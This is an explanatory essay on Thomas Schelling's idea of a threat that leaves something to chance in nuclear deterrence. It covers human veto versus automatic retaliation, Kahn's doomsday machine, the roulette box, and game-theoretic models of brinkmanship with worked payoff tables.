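# Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, between human veto and automatic retaliation

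## Human veto, automatic retaliation and the credibility of nuclear threats

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It addresses a problem that arose after the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons in 1949. An opponent that can strike back has good reason to doubt that a state would carry out a threat of nuclear war.

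A nuclear threat is open to doubt when both sides have second-strike forces, meaning nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack well enough to do unbearable damage in return. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an attacker cannot find them all at once. Two states with such forces live under mutual assured destruction, in which both societies perish whichever strikes first. A leader who carried out a nuclear threat would therefore destroy their own country along with the enemy's.

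### What a threat has to do

Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from starting an action, while compellence uses one to make someone act or stop acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling chose the word "compellence" for want of a better one and wrote that the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, preferably forever, but to compel it has to start something and keep it up until the opponent gives way. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can stall, and it must be able to bear what it has started. Someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless another person moves is not believable until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage. Any threat also needs a matching assurance, because "One more step and I shoot" deters only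 a listener who thinks that standing still is safe.

Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that the threatener will carry out the threat. Schelling noted in 1960 that it may depend on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) that a threatener suffers this harm only if the threat fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to deliver when the promise succeeds. Opponents therefore know that bluffing is easy, because a threat that works requires no sacrifice.

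Schelling took the national border as a rough dividing line between threats that are credible by nature and threats that a government has to make credible. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. An American president who kept the promise to strike Russia would risk a Soviet missile attack on American cities that the war had so far spared.

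Even the threat to avenge an attack on the homeland is less credible than it looks. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, thought that a president whose anger abated for long enough would see that retaliation could not undo the damage. Revenge might then make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. Kahn also argued that if the United States threatened general war over minor provocations, its allies would find the threat too dangerous to live with if it was credible and useless as protection if it was not. Wohlstetter (2010) quotes both passages in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings.

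The nuclear threat is weakest against minor provocations. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union taking Berlin in small steps, first sending military advisers, then some tank brigades, then closing a road. No one would think any single step worth a nuclear war. Strategists call this approach "salami tactics".

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves is the "chicken" and loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. The philosopher Bertrand Russell used this sport of "youthful degenerates" to ridicule the nuclear policies of East and West in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Game theorists have since used it to model crises. The table below uses Slantchev's numbers for a crisis between two states, A and B. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

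| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to drive on, A swerves and gets −1 rather than −5. If A expects B to swerve, A drives on and gets 1. The payoffs in the table don't determine which side swerves. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), each side drives on with a probability of one in five. Each then averages −0.2 whether it swerves or drives on, and they collide 4% of the time.

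A nuclear war would be much worse than −5. If the payoff in the bottom right-hand cell is −1,000 instead, each side drives on with a probability of only one in a thousand. This illustrates the credibility problem, since the worse the collision would be, the less either side can believe that the other will risk it.

Now suppose that B pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while A is watching. B can only drive on, so A has to choose between −1 and the collision, and swerves. B gets 1 instead of the −0.2 it could have expected. Being able to swerve had hurt B, because A had been counting on B to do it. Schelling compares the move to an army burning the bridge behind it. He borrows a phrase from accident law to say that the other side now has the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision.

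Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver can see the commitment and the driver who makes it cannot take it back, as Slantchev points out. If both drivers do it at the same moment, neither can swerve to avoid a crash.

A locked-in threat also has to work nearly every time. A might fail to notice the flying wheel, or notice it too late. With the payoffs in the table, B still does better without a wheel than with one as long as the probability of this is below one in five. If the collision payoff is −1,000, the probability has to be below one in a thousand. A worse collision therefore makes an ordinary threat hard to believe and leaves a locked-in threat very little room for error.

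### A person who can refuse and a machine that cannot

A human veto is a person's power to refuse, at the last moment, to carry out a nuclear threat. It is valuable when something goes wrong. Slantchev describes the "fail-safe" procedure for American bombers in the Cold War. In a crisis, the crews flew to set points outside Soviet territory and waited there. They went home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a crew with a broken radio would turn back.

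But a veto also gives the defender a way to back down. Schelling thought it would be hard to keep Soviet leaders from expecting the Americans to think again and find a reason to give them one more chance. An aggressor who expects the defender to reconsider may decide that it is safe to make the first move.

Leaders have tried to convince adversaries that they would have no choice about retaliating. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, who takes the story from Harriman's article in *Life* magazine, suspected that Khrushchev may have had no missiles to fire at Washington at the time. On October 22, 1962, at the start of the public phase of the Cuban missile crisis,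 President Kennedy similarly declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This conflicted with his administration's policy of fitting the response to the provocation. Schelling still found the threat not entirely incredible, since merely affirming such a policy in a crisis must have made all-out war somewhat more likely after a single explosion. But he doubted that the United States should base its deterrent on guesses about a president's temper.

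Automatic retaliation is a response that a machine carries out once set conditions are met, with no further human decision. An opponent who knows about the machine and understands it therefore has no reason to hope that someone will decide not to retaliate.

A warning system must be sensitive enough to detect scattered attacks as well as massed ones, and Slantchev argues that such a sensitive system will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. A person with a veto may stop a false alarm from leading to war, but a machine that retaliates automatically will not. Having a person judge the alarms would solve this, but the system would no longer be automatic, and the opponent could again hope to avoid retaliation.

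### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a chapter that *Air Force Magazine* later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that the United States could build, for about $10 billion, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, connected to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

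According to the list that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three, and its price was low enough that Kahn could count it as cheap. He wrote that, coding errors aside, it would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack.

According to the magazine's introduction, Kahn's machine dramatised the orthodox view around 1960 that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable. Kahn thought that view was wrong and used the machine to show what it would look like if built. He was not recommending the machine. He called his imaginary devices "almost caricaturized" and hoped that they would clarify strategic thinking.

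A second device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, applied the same principle to lesser disputes. Its computer would monitor world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, with the end of the world as the penalty for any violation. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to respond quickly with its own machine and code. The first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine, so each side's machine would violate the other's code. Neither side could yield, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels.

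Kahn rejected the doomsday machine mainly on grounds of control. He granted that it "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work", but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving the trigger back to human leaders would not have satisfied him either, because he thought no Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

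Kahn had other reasons for rejecting such a machine. Building one might provoke an opponent as much as anything short of an attack, and some people would find it more provoking than an attack. Most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy one. Both the United States and the Soviet Union also had too much to lose. Kahn had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and draw up a formal requirement for it, and he was surprised by how unanimously people rejected it.

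The argument that nuclear powers have too much to lose is the least secure of these, because it depends on which states have nuclear weapons. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn himself expected that states "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all" would one day have advanced weapons. Kahn has so far been right about the superpowers. The Soviet Perimeter system, the closest thing to a doomsday machine that either is known to have built, was only partly automatic.

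Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the machine famous. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls in an extract published by WTTW that Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone, and an American bomber sent by a rogue commander sets it off. The machine is as dangerous as one that had been announced, but it cannot deter the attack because a secret commitment deters nobody.

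Kahn's third device, which he called the Homicide Pact, is closer to real policy. If deterrence fails, each side automatically destroys the other. This is roughly mutual assured destruction without the human choice. Kahn saw many of the same drawbacks in it, in a less extreme form. He thought its major advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own country's equipment, which mattered to practical men if not to intellectuals. He considered the pact especially dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

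Wohlstetter summarises Kahn's evidence that people would give up some safety from attack for safety from accidents. Offered a choice between an invulnerable force with a 1% risk of accidental war and a force that was secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, most people preferred the second. The choice was hypothetical, and a government in a crisis might choose differently. Kahn also suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation better than the certainty of some lesser harm. If that is right, a threat of nuclear war can be useful without being certain.

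Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, reach a similar conclusion by considering accidents. Threats can fail or be carried out by mistake, so a strategist should use the smallest one that works. If a threat were sure to succeed, its size would not matter, because nobody would ever carry it out. Nobody can be confident that a small nuclear war would stay small, but a state can reduce its threat by making war less than certain. Schelling proposed that the state do this by giving up control over whether war happens while keeping control over how likely it is. The question is whether a risk that nobody fully controls can make a nuclear threat believable without an irrevocable machine, and what danger of accidents it would bring.

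## How Schelling's threat of shared risk works

A threatener who leaves something to chance starts a process that may end in disaster but that the opponent can stop by giving way. Schelling wrote that with such threats "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". For the threat to work, the opponent only has to believe that a nuclear war might happen, not that anyone would choose one.

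Schelling's simplest example is two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. If the first person instead rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the threat is more impressive, even though that person is no more willing to drown than before. The rocking has to be dangerous, because just saying that the boat might tip over would not convince anyone.

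### A slope instead of a cliff

Brinkmanship means deliberately creating such a shared risk to make an opponent give way. The word suggests two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff, but Schelling thought people were wrong to picture the edge as sharp. If the edge is sharp and the ground is firm, a climber can stand safely right beside it. He can then frighten the other climber only by threatening to jump, which nobody would believe.

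Schelling's brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and a climber could slip anywhere on it. The slope is irregular, so neither the climbers nor the onlookers know exactly how great the danger is or how much a few more steps would add to it. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Dixit and colleagues quote, Schelling adds loose pebbles and gusts of wind. A climber who moves down this slope can credibly threaten to fall by accident and pull the other climber down too.

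In a crisis, moving down the slope means making everyone a little less sure that the conflict will stay under control. Schelling's examples include breaking limits that both sides had observed, introducing new weapons and taking on headstrong allies. A government cannot raise the risk just by announcing it. Schelling mocks the idea of telling an enemy that one was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday but is 7% ready today.

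Some of this risk arises without anyone planning it. When the Soviet Union acted aggressively, tension rose and the United States put its forces on alert. Schelling thought forces on alert were more likely to react to a false alarm. Soviet leaders could therefore see that the danger of war rose and fell with their behaviour, even if they were sure that no American president would choose war. The United States had good reasons to take such precautions anyway, so it might make this threat without realising it.

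A threat of this kind can also stay credible after an opponent defies it and nothing happens, whereas an ordinary threat would lose credibility. Schelling argued that if Soviet leaders created a crisis and no war followed, they would have little reason to think the next crisis safer. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is harmless. The argument is strongest when the risk is small and crises are few. If each crisis carried a 1% risk of war, the chance of getting through ten of them would still be about 90%, so ten peaceful endings would hardly count against that estimate. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50% per crisis, because the chance of getting through all ten would then be only about one in a thousand.

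### Why a small risk can work where a certain disaster cannot

Schelling approached the idea through randomised threats, in which the threatener commits to punishing with a certain probability. A lottery can divide something otherwise indivisible. A government that needs only some of its eligible citizens as soldiers can draft them by lot instead of drafting everyone for a shorter time. In the same way, someone who has a grenade but would prefer tear gas can threaten a small chance that the grenade will go off.

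In Schelling's game, the opponent decides whether to give way or defy, and the threatener then decides whether to punish defiance. Schelling did not specify how much each side loses in a disaster, so the table uses a loss of 100 for each.

| Outcome | Threatener's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent gives way | 1 | 0 |
| The opponent defies and no disaster follows | 0 | 1 |
| The opponent defies and disaster follows | −100 | −100 |

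If the threatener makes no commitment, the opponent defies, because the threatener would rather have 0 than −100. Suppose the threatener can commit to a 2% chance of disaster if the opponent defies. Defiance then gives the opponent a 98% chance of 1 and a 2% chance of −100. This averages −1.02, so the opponent does better by giving way.

A commitment to certain disaster would also have worked on this opponent, but the smaller threat is better when threats sometimes fail. Suppose the opponent defies 5% of the time whatever the threatener does. Committing to certain disaster then gives the threatener an average payoff of −4.05, which is worse than making no threat. The 2% threat gives an average of 0.85.

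A threat may fail because the threatener has misjudged what the opponent wants, the message doesn't get through, or the opponent is unable to comply. Schelling's calculation assumes that failure is equally likely whatever the size of the threat, which he called a somewhat special assumption. It fits breakdowns in communication better than it fits burglars, more of whom will presumably stay at home if the chance of arrest goes up. Against such opponents, a smaller threat fails more often, and the threatener has to weigh this against the lesser harm from each failure. In either case, the opponent prefers to defy the threat if the risk is below a minimum, and the threatener does better to make no threat if the risk is above a maximum.

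Disaster may also strike before a willing opponent has time to comply. Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver until the car speeds up, and from then on both are in danger for at least as long as the hitchhiker takes to understand and obey. The driver can use this threat only if the risk during that time is tolerable. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no way to make the threat.

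Compellence usually requires the threatener to act first. An excessive deterrent threat may simply be unnecessary, but a government cannot make nuclear war certain and then wait for the enemy to comply. It can create a small risk of war and wait, provided the enemy can comply soon. Schelling therefore called the small-probability threat "a superior and necessary alternative" in such cases.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, get a similar result in a model of blackmail between two countries. An aggressor demands a steady stream of payments from a weaker country, and a war would hurt them both. If the aggressor can only start a war or refrain, the victim pays nothing, because it knows the aggressor would refrain. If the aggressor can also take a visible action that leads to war with some probability below one, there is an equilibrium in which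 the victim hands over nearly everything it would lose in a war. The aggressor takes this action whenever the victim stops paying, because if it let one missed payment pass, the victim would expect to get away with missing the rest. The risk of war only has to be small enough for the aggressor to prefer it to losing all future payments.

The victim always pays in this equilibrium, and war never breaks out. But the same game has other equilibria in which the aggressor sometimes takes the risky action, and some of those end in war.

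Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the model with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence, including preparations for an invasion of Britain. D'Eon wanted an allowance and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have ruined d'Eon as well as embarrassed the king, so the French court did not take that threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, any of which might have prompted the English to look for the documents and steal them. The king granted both requests.

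In this model the aggressor freely chooses whether to take each gamble, and the gamble is credible because it is small compared with what the aggressor hopes to gain. A threatener therefore needs an uncertain outcome, but may not need an irrevocable process.

### The roulette box

Schelling's ideal device for compellence is a little black box that contains a roulette wheel and a mechanism that would unquestionably provoke total war. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off the mechanism. The owner demonstrates to the Soviet Union that the box will keep running until the Soviets meet the owner's demands, and that the owner cannot stop it. The owner does not claim that they would choose war if the wrong number came up, because the mechanism would go off without any decision.

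Schelling also considers a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week that the enemy fails to comply. If the weekly risk is *p* and each week's draw is independent of the others, the chance of disaster within *n* weeks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the result for weekly risks of 1% and 2%.

| Time without compliance | 1% a week | 2% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 weeks | 9.6% | 18.3% |
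| 26 weeks | 23.0% | 40.9% |
| 52 weeks | 40.7% | 65.0% |

If the risk of disaster is 1% a week, disaster becomes more likely than not after 69 weeks. Someone who would accept the risk for a week might well refuse it for a year, so a threatener who starts such a process needs a reason to expect a quick answer.

The totals in the table show the risk as measured from the start. An enemy who has already held out for ten weeks faces a 1% risk in the eleventh, the same as in the first. If holding out for another week was worth that risk before, it still is, unless something else has changed. A constant weekly risk may therefore fail to make a determined enemy back down, even though the cumulative risk keeps growing.

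The risk in a real crisis is unlikely to stay constant. In their model of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit and colleagues assume that the daily risk of disaster, if neither side gives way, rises from 1% on October 16 to 10% on October 22, 75% on October 27 and 100% on October 28. The last figure reflects their assumption that the American invasion plans would have gone into effect that day if Khrushchev had not given way. After allowing for the chance that one side gives way on any of these days, they calculate a cumulative risk of 58%. They describe the inputs as informed guesses, so the total is only a rough estimate.

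Schelling also describes a version of the box that uses ordinary military equipment. A European country with a modest nuclear force wants the Soviet Union to leave Hungary. The Soviet Union would ignore a threat of terrible damage, because carrying it out would be suicidal for the smaller country. Instead, the country sends a nuclear-armed missile over the Soviet Union every day, with a random device that detonates the weapon somewhere along the way unless the Soviets shoot the missile down first. Some of the weapons might explode over cities and others over deserted areas.

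The explosions would do damage, but Schelling thought the main pressure would come from the danger that the Soviet response, and the country's answer to it, would lead to all-out war. The country only has to keep sending missiles, without showing that it would choose such a war, because the Soviet Union may reasonably doubt that either side knows how to keep the exchange limited. Schelling meant this as an analogy for less obvious cases, in which the risk of a larger war is also part of the pressure.

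### Guessing about intentions and uncertainty about events

This threat differs from a policy of keeping the enemy guessing about whether one will respond. Schelling thought such a policy could look like a bluff, because a government that says it may retaliate also admits that it may not and that it is still free to choose. The enemy then only has to guess what the government will prefer after the attack. It may well guess that the government will prefer peace, particularly if the aggression comes in moderate steps, and the government confirms this guess if it does nothing.

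The situation changes if the government does not know what will happen either. Suppose it has sent troops into or near a neutral country and is no longer sure it could stay out of a fight if someone invaded. The enemy may know that the government wants to avoid war and still have reason to worry. In Schelling's view, it can make sense to keep an enemy guessing, as long as the enemy is not guessing about the government's motives.

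Seibt (2026), in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, applies the idea to Taiwan, where US ability and desire to fight are increasingly in doubt. Seibt suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might make deterrence hold there, but warns that it would be precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions. Even when the uncertainty is real, it deters only if the other side notices it and takes it seriously.

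Schelling attributed much of this uncertainty to the way governments make decisions. They act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, so they may do something irrevocable because of a false alarm. Messages get lost, machines fail, and people panic or misuse their authority. Two governments may also misjudge each other's commitments and end up in positions from which neither is willing to retreat, especially if retreating would temporarily expose it to attack.

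Even an orderly government with fairly cool-headed leaders is unpredictable in a crisis. The people who take part in the decision differ in their values and in their estimates of the enemy. The result may depend on who is in the room, who argues most forcefully and whether the staff have finished a particular study. An official with delegated authority may decide differently than the president or cabinet would have. Constitutional questions may remain open because nobody can settle them in advance, and secrecy limits how far a government can prepare. Schelling also points to the limits of people's intellect and emotions under strain. He concludes that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency it can foresee, let alone those it can't.

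A government is unlikely to tell an enemy that its imperfect control over its own actions is part of its strategy. Schelling thought it didn't need to, because these things "go without saying". He also thought the idea was worth understanding even for governments that would never use it on purpose, because an enemy might use it against them, or they might owe some of their influence to it without knowing.

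### Automating the response, automating the risk and loosening control

In a footnote to the roulette box, Schelling suggests that the tactic may be less risky if the mechanism is more automatic, because the enemy then has less reason "to test my intentions in a war of nerves", which would prolong the danger. If the owner could switch off the box, the enemy might hold out while the wheel kept spinning, hoping that the owner would lose their nerve first. The enemy gains nothing by waiting if the owner cannot switch it off.

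The total risk depends on the weekly risk and the length of the contest. A box with a 2% weekly risk that makes the enemy comply after four weeks carries a total risk of 7.8%. A box with a 1% weekly risk that the enemy endures for ten weeks carries 9.6%. The 2% box is safer in this case because it works faster, but if the enemy also endures it for ten weeks, its total risk is 18.3%. Schelling gave no evidence about how much automation would shorten a contest. If the enemy misunderstands the box or cannot comply quickly, automation makes things worse, because the owner cannot stop the box after seeing that the threat has failed.

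Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, supports the premise that time matters. In this model, a conventional war between nuclear powers has a constant rate of nuclear escalation, *n*. The war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the defender's chance of winning and α is a scaling constant, so lopsided wars end sooner than balanced ones. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. If *n* is 0.1 and α is 1, that probability is 2.4% when the sides are evenly matched and 0.9% when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

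Schram points out that an opponent can also shorten the danger by winning quickly, and suggests that this may be why Soviet leaders crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. If so, a shared risk may lead an opponent to escalate when the threatener hoped for a retreat.

Schram's model has a higher rate of nuclear escalation when states have more automated or more decentralised launch decisions. This does not directly contradict Schelling, because Schram is writing about automating the decision to launch, whereas Schelling's box automates a lottery that runs until the enemy complies. Most of Schelling's practical examples involve neither design.

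When retaliation is automatic, as with Kahn's doomsday machine, chance enters only through malfunctions and false alarms. These create a standing risk, a chance of disaster that exists whatever the opponent does. The opponent cannot remove that risk by giving way, so it adds danger but provides no extra leverage.

Automating the risk means letting a machine, such as the roulette box, run the lottery. The owner chooses the odds beforehand, and disaster remains uncertain even if the opponent defies the threat. Most of the danger is conditional risk, the extra chance of disaster that arises only if the opponent defies. But someone or something has to judge whether the opponent has met the demands, and Schelling's sketch leaves this out. If the owner judges, they can pretend to be satisfied and stop the box, so the opponent again has a reason to wait. If a machine judges, it may fail to recognise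 compliance.

Loosening control means entering a situation in which people still make the decisions, but no leader can be sure of controlling all of them. Dixit and colleagues call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and the Communists could lower or raise the risk by their response. One success does not show that the risk caused it, but the case illustrates a threat of shared risk that did not depend on a machine.

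| Design | What follows defiance | Who or what determines the outcome | How the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating the response | Certain disaster, if the machine works | A machine | It cannot end once the machine has reacted |
| Automating the risk | A lottery with odds set in advance | A machine | The opponent complies |
| Loosening control | A risk that nobody can measure exactly | Many people, along with accidents | Either side backs down, if its leaders can still restrain their forces |

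Loosening control is the only middle path between a human veto and automatic retaliation. When leaders loosen control, people can still refuse to take the next step toward war, but nobody can count on all of them to refuse. The roulette box is a compromise only about the size of the threat. A 1% risk of war lies between no war and certain war, but the box's owner has no more of a veto than the owner of a doomsday machine.

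Loosening control makes the odds of war much harder to set. According to Dixit and colleagues, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade of Cuba began. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior participant, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They knew less than the president did about how much control the leaders were losing over events.

Loosening control can also weaken the assurance that the danger will stop if the opponent gives way. Dixit and colleagues point out that if Soviet leaders had doubted Kennedy's ability to restrain generals such as Curtis LeMay, who wanted to attack Cuba even after the crisis, they would have seen no benefit in withdrawing the missiles. A leader therefore has to give up enough control to make the risk real while keeping enough to end the danger if the opponent backs down.

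Leaders who can call off the danger may lose their nerve and do so, which gives the opponent a reason to hold out. Schelling accepted that creating a reversible risk does not guarantee victory. But he thought it still helped a side that would otherwise have lost by default, because the opponent would now have to endure the danger too.

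## How much risk a threat needs and how much the threatener can bear

A simple model shows how to calculate the minimum risk that will move the target and the maximum that the threatener can bear.

Suppose the target gains *g* if it defies the threat and no disaster follows, loses *D* in a disaster and gets nothing if it gives way. The threat creates a probability *q* of disaster if the target defies. Defiance is then worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qD* on average, and the target gives way when this is below zero. That happens when

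*q* > *g*/(*g* + *D*)

The threatener gains *s* if the target gives way and loses *L* in a disaster. It also has to allow for a target that will not give way at any level of risk. If the probability of facing such a target is π, the threat is worth (1 − π)*s* − π*qL* on average. Making no threat is worth nothing, so the threat is worth making only when

*q* < (1 − π)*s*/(π*L*)

The table uses *g* = 5, *D* = 100, *s* = 10 and *L* = 100.

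| Chance that the target is unyielding (π) | Minimum risk that works | Maximum risk worth creating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | No limit |
| 20% | 4.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 4.3% |

With these payoffs, the threatener has no usable threat once π passes about 68%. At 70%, for example, any risk large enough to move an ordinary target is too dangerous for the threatener. A threatener who is 95% sure that the target can be moved could bear the risk of threatening certain disaster, provided the target believed the threat.

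If π is 20%, the threatener averages 7 at a risk of 5% and 0 at a risk of 40%. It therefore does best just above the minimum risk needed, but it has to guess that minimum because it does not know exactly what the target wants or fears. Guessing too low is the worse mistake. At a risk of 4%, every target defies and the threatener averages −4, while at 10%, twice what it needs, it still averages 6.

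A worse disaster lowers both limits. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war instead of 100, the minimum falls to 0.5% and the maximum, with π at 20%, falls from 40% to 4%. The threatener can still find a usable risk, but it has to control it much more precisely.

### Standing risk and conditional risk

The model so far assumes that the danger disappears if the target gives way. Some of it may remain, for instance because forces on alert can still react to a false alarm. Let *r*_c be the risk of disaster if the target complies and *r*_d the risk if it defies. Complying now costs the target *r*_c*D* on average, so the target gives way when

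(*r*_d − *r*_c)*D* > (1 − *r*_d)*g*

Here *r*_c is the standing risk, and *r*_d − *r*_c is the conditional risk. If both *r*_c and *r*_d are 20%, the left side is zero and the target defies, although it is in far more danger than a target facing a conditional risk of 5%.

Standing risk does help the threatener very slightly. A target that may die in a disaster anyway is less likely to enjoy what it gains by defying, so it needs a little less persuading. The next table shows how small this effect is and how much the threatener loses by running the risk. It keeps the same payoffs, sets π at 20% and assumes the threatener created the standing risk to make the threat.

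| Standing risk | Conditional risk needed | Total risk if the target defies | Threatener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 points | 4.8% | 7.0 |
| 2% | 4.7 points | 6.7% | 4.9 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.3 points | 14.3% | −3.7 |

A standing risk of 10% lowers the conditional risk the threatener needs by half a percentage point, but it makes the threat not worth making, because the threatener bears the standing risk even when the threat succeeds. With these numbers, the threat stops being worthwhile once the standing risk passes 6.6%.

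A state that raises its alert level when challenged and lowers it once the challenge ends therefore gets more leverage from the same amount of danger than a state that keeps its forces on alert all the time. The state that is always on alert also risks an accident in years without a crisis. If the crisis takes a week to subside after the target complies, the risk during that week also counts toward *r*_c.

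### When both sides can hold out

In the simple model, the threatener makes its threat and waits. In a real crisis it can also lose its nerve, and each side tries to work out which of them will do so first. The political scientist Robert Powell spent much of his career on this problem. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail:

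resolve = (gain from winning + cost of giving way) / (gain from winning + cost of disaster)

If the target loses nothing by giving way, its resolve equals the minimum risk from the simple model, *g*/(*g* + *D*). If it loses 5 by giving way, perhaps through humiliation, its resolve doubles from 4.8% to 9.5%, and the threatener has to create twice as much risk. A face-saving concession, such as Kennedy's secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey, reduces the risk the threatener has to create.

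Powell first considers what happens if both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute state then knows that its opponent will outlast it, so it gives way at once rather than run a risk for nothing, and there is no crisis. Powell applies this to attempts by the United States to overthrow the government of a small nuclear state. That government will usually accept far more risk to survive than the United States would to remove it, so he expects the United States to hold back.

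Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the two sides bid amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides bear the amount of risk in the lower bid, because the danger lasts until one side drops out. As the crisis goes on, each side learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought.

The states in Powell's auction run much less risk than their resolve would allow. In his main example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state with a resolve of 10% would accept a 10% risk if that guaranteed victory, but here it runs a risk of about 1.5%, because holding out a little longer makes victory only somewhat more likely. A government that backs down at low risk may therefore have been willing to accept a much higher risk for a better chance of winning.

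Powell also uses the auction to answer critics such as Richard Betts, who called Schelling's approach "risk-maximizing". Leaders in real crises are usually cautious, and critics have taken this as evidence against the theory. In Powell's account, leaders hate every increase in risk and continue only because they hate backing down more. This makes the theory compatible with cautious leaders but harder to test, because both boldness and caution fit it.

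The danger is greatest when the two sides seem about equally resolute. Powell varies how tough one state believes its opponent to be. The risk is low if the opponent looks weak, rises as it looks tougher, and falls again once it is clearly the more resolute. Deterrence can therefore fail even if both governments are rational and neither misunderstands the rules of the game.

Missile defence reduces the expected damage from a disaster and so lets a state run more risk. If winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth -100, a defence that halves the expected damage raises a state's resolve from 9% to 17%. Powell finds that the United States would then press harder in a crisis with a resolute small nuclear state, and that the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States would go up until the defence was close to perfect. His numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism does not depend on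 anyone overestimating the defence.

The 2003 auction simplifies models that Powell built in the 1980s. He examined resolve in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) treated a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. In his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, the chapter *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* considers only very short crises, to simplify the mathematics. The next chapter, *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, covers longer ones. All this work assumes that a crisis can escape its leaders' control, which Powell had questioned in 1985.

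### Does it matter how fast the risk rises?

A threatener does not necessarily frighten an opponent more by making the danger grow faster. In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986), the economist Barry Nalebuff found that the total risk the two sides run does not depend on how steeply it rises over time. Powell explains that states care about risk, not time, so they drop out sooner if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly.

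An enemy who would endure a weekly risk of 1% from Schelling's roulette box for ten weeks accepts a total risk of 9.6%. At 2% a week, the enemy reaches the same total and gives up after five weeks. The owner of the box wins in half the time but runs the same total risk.

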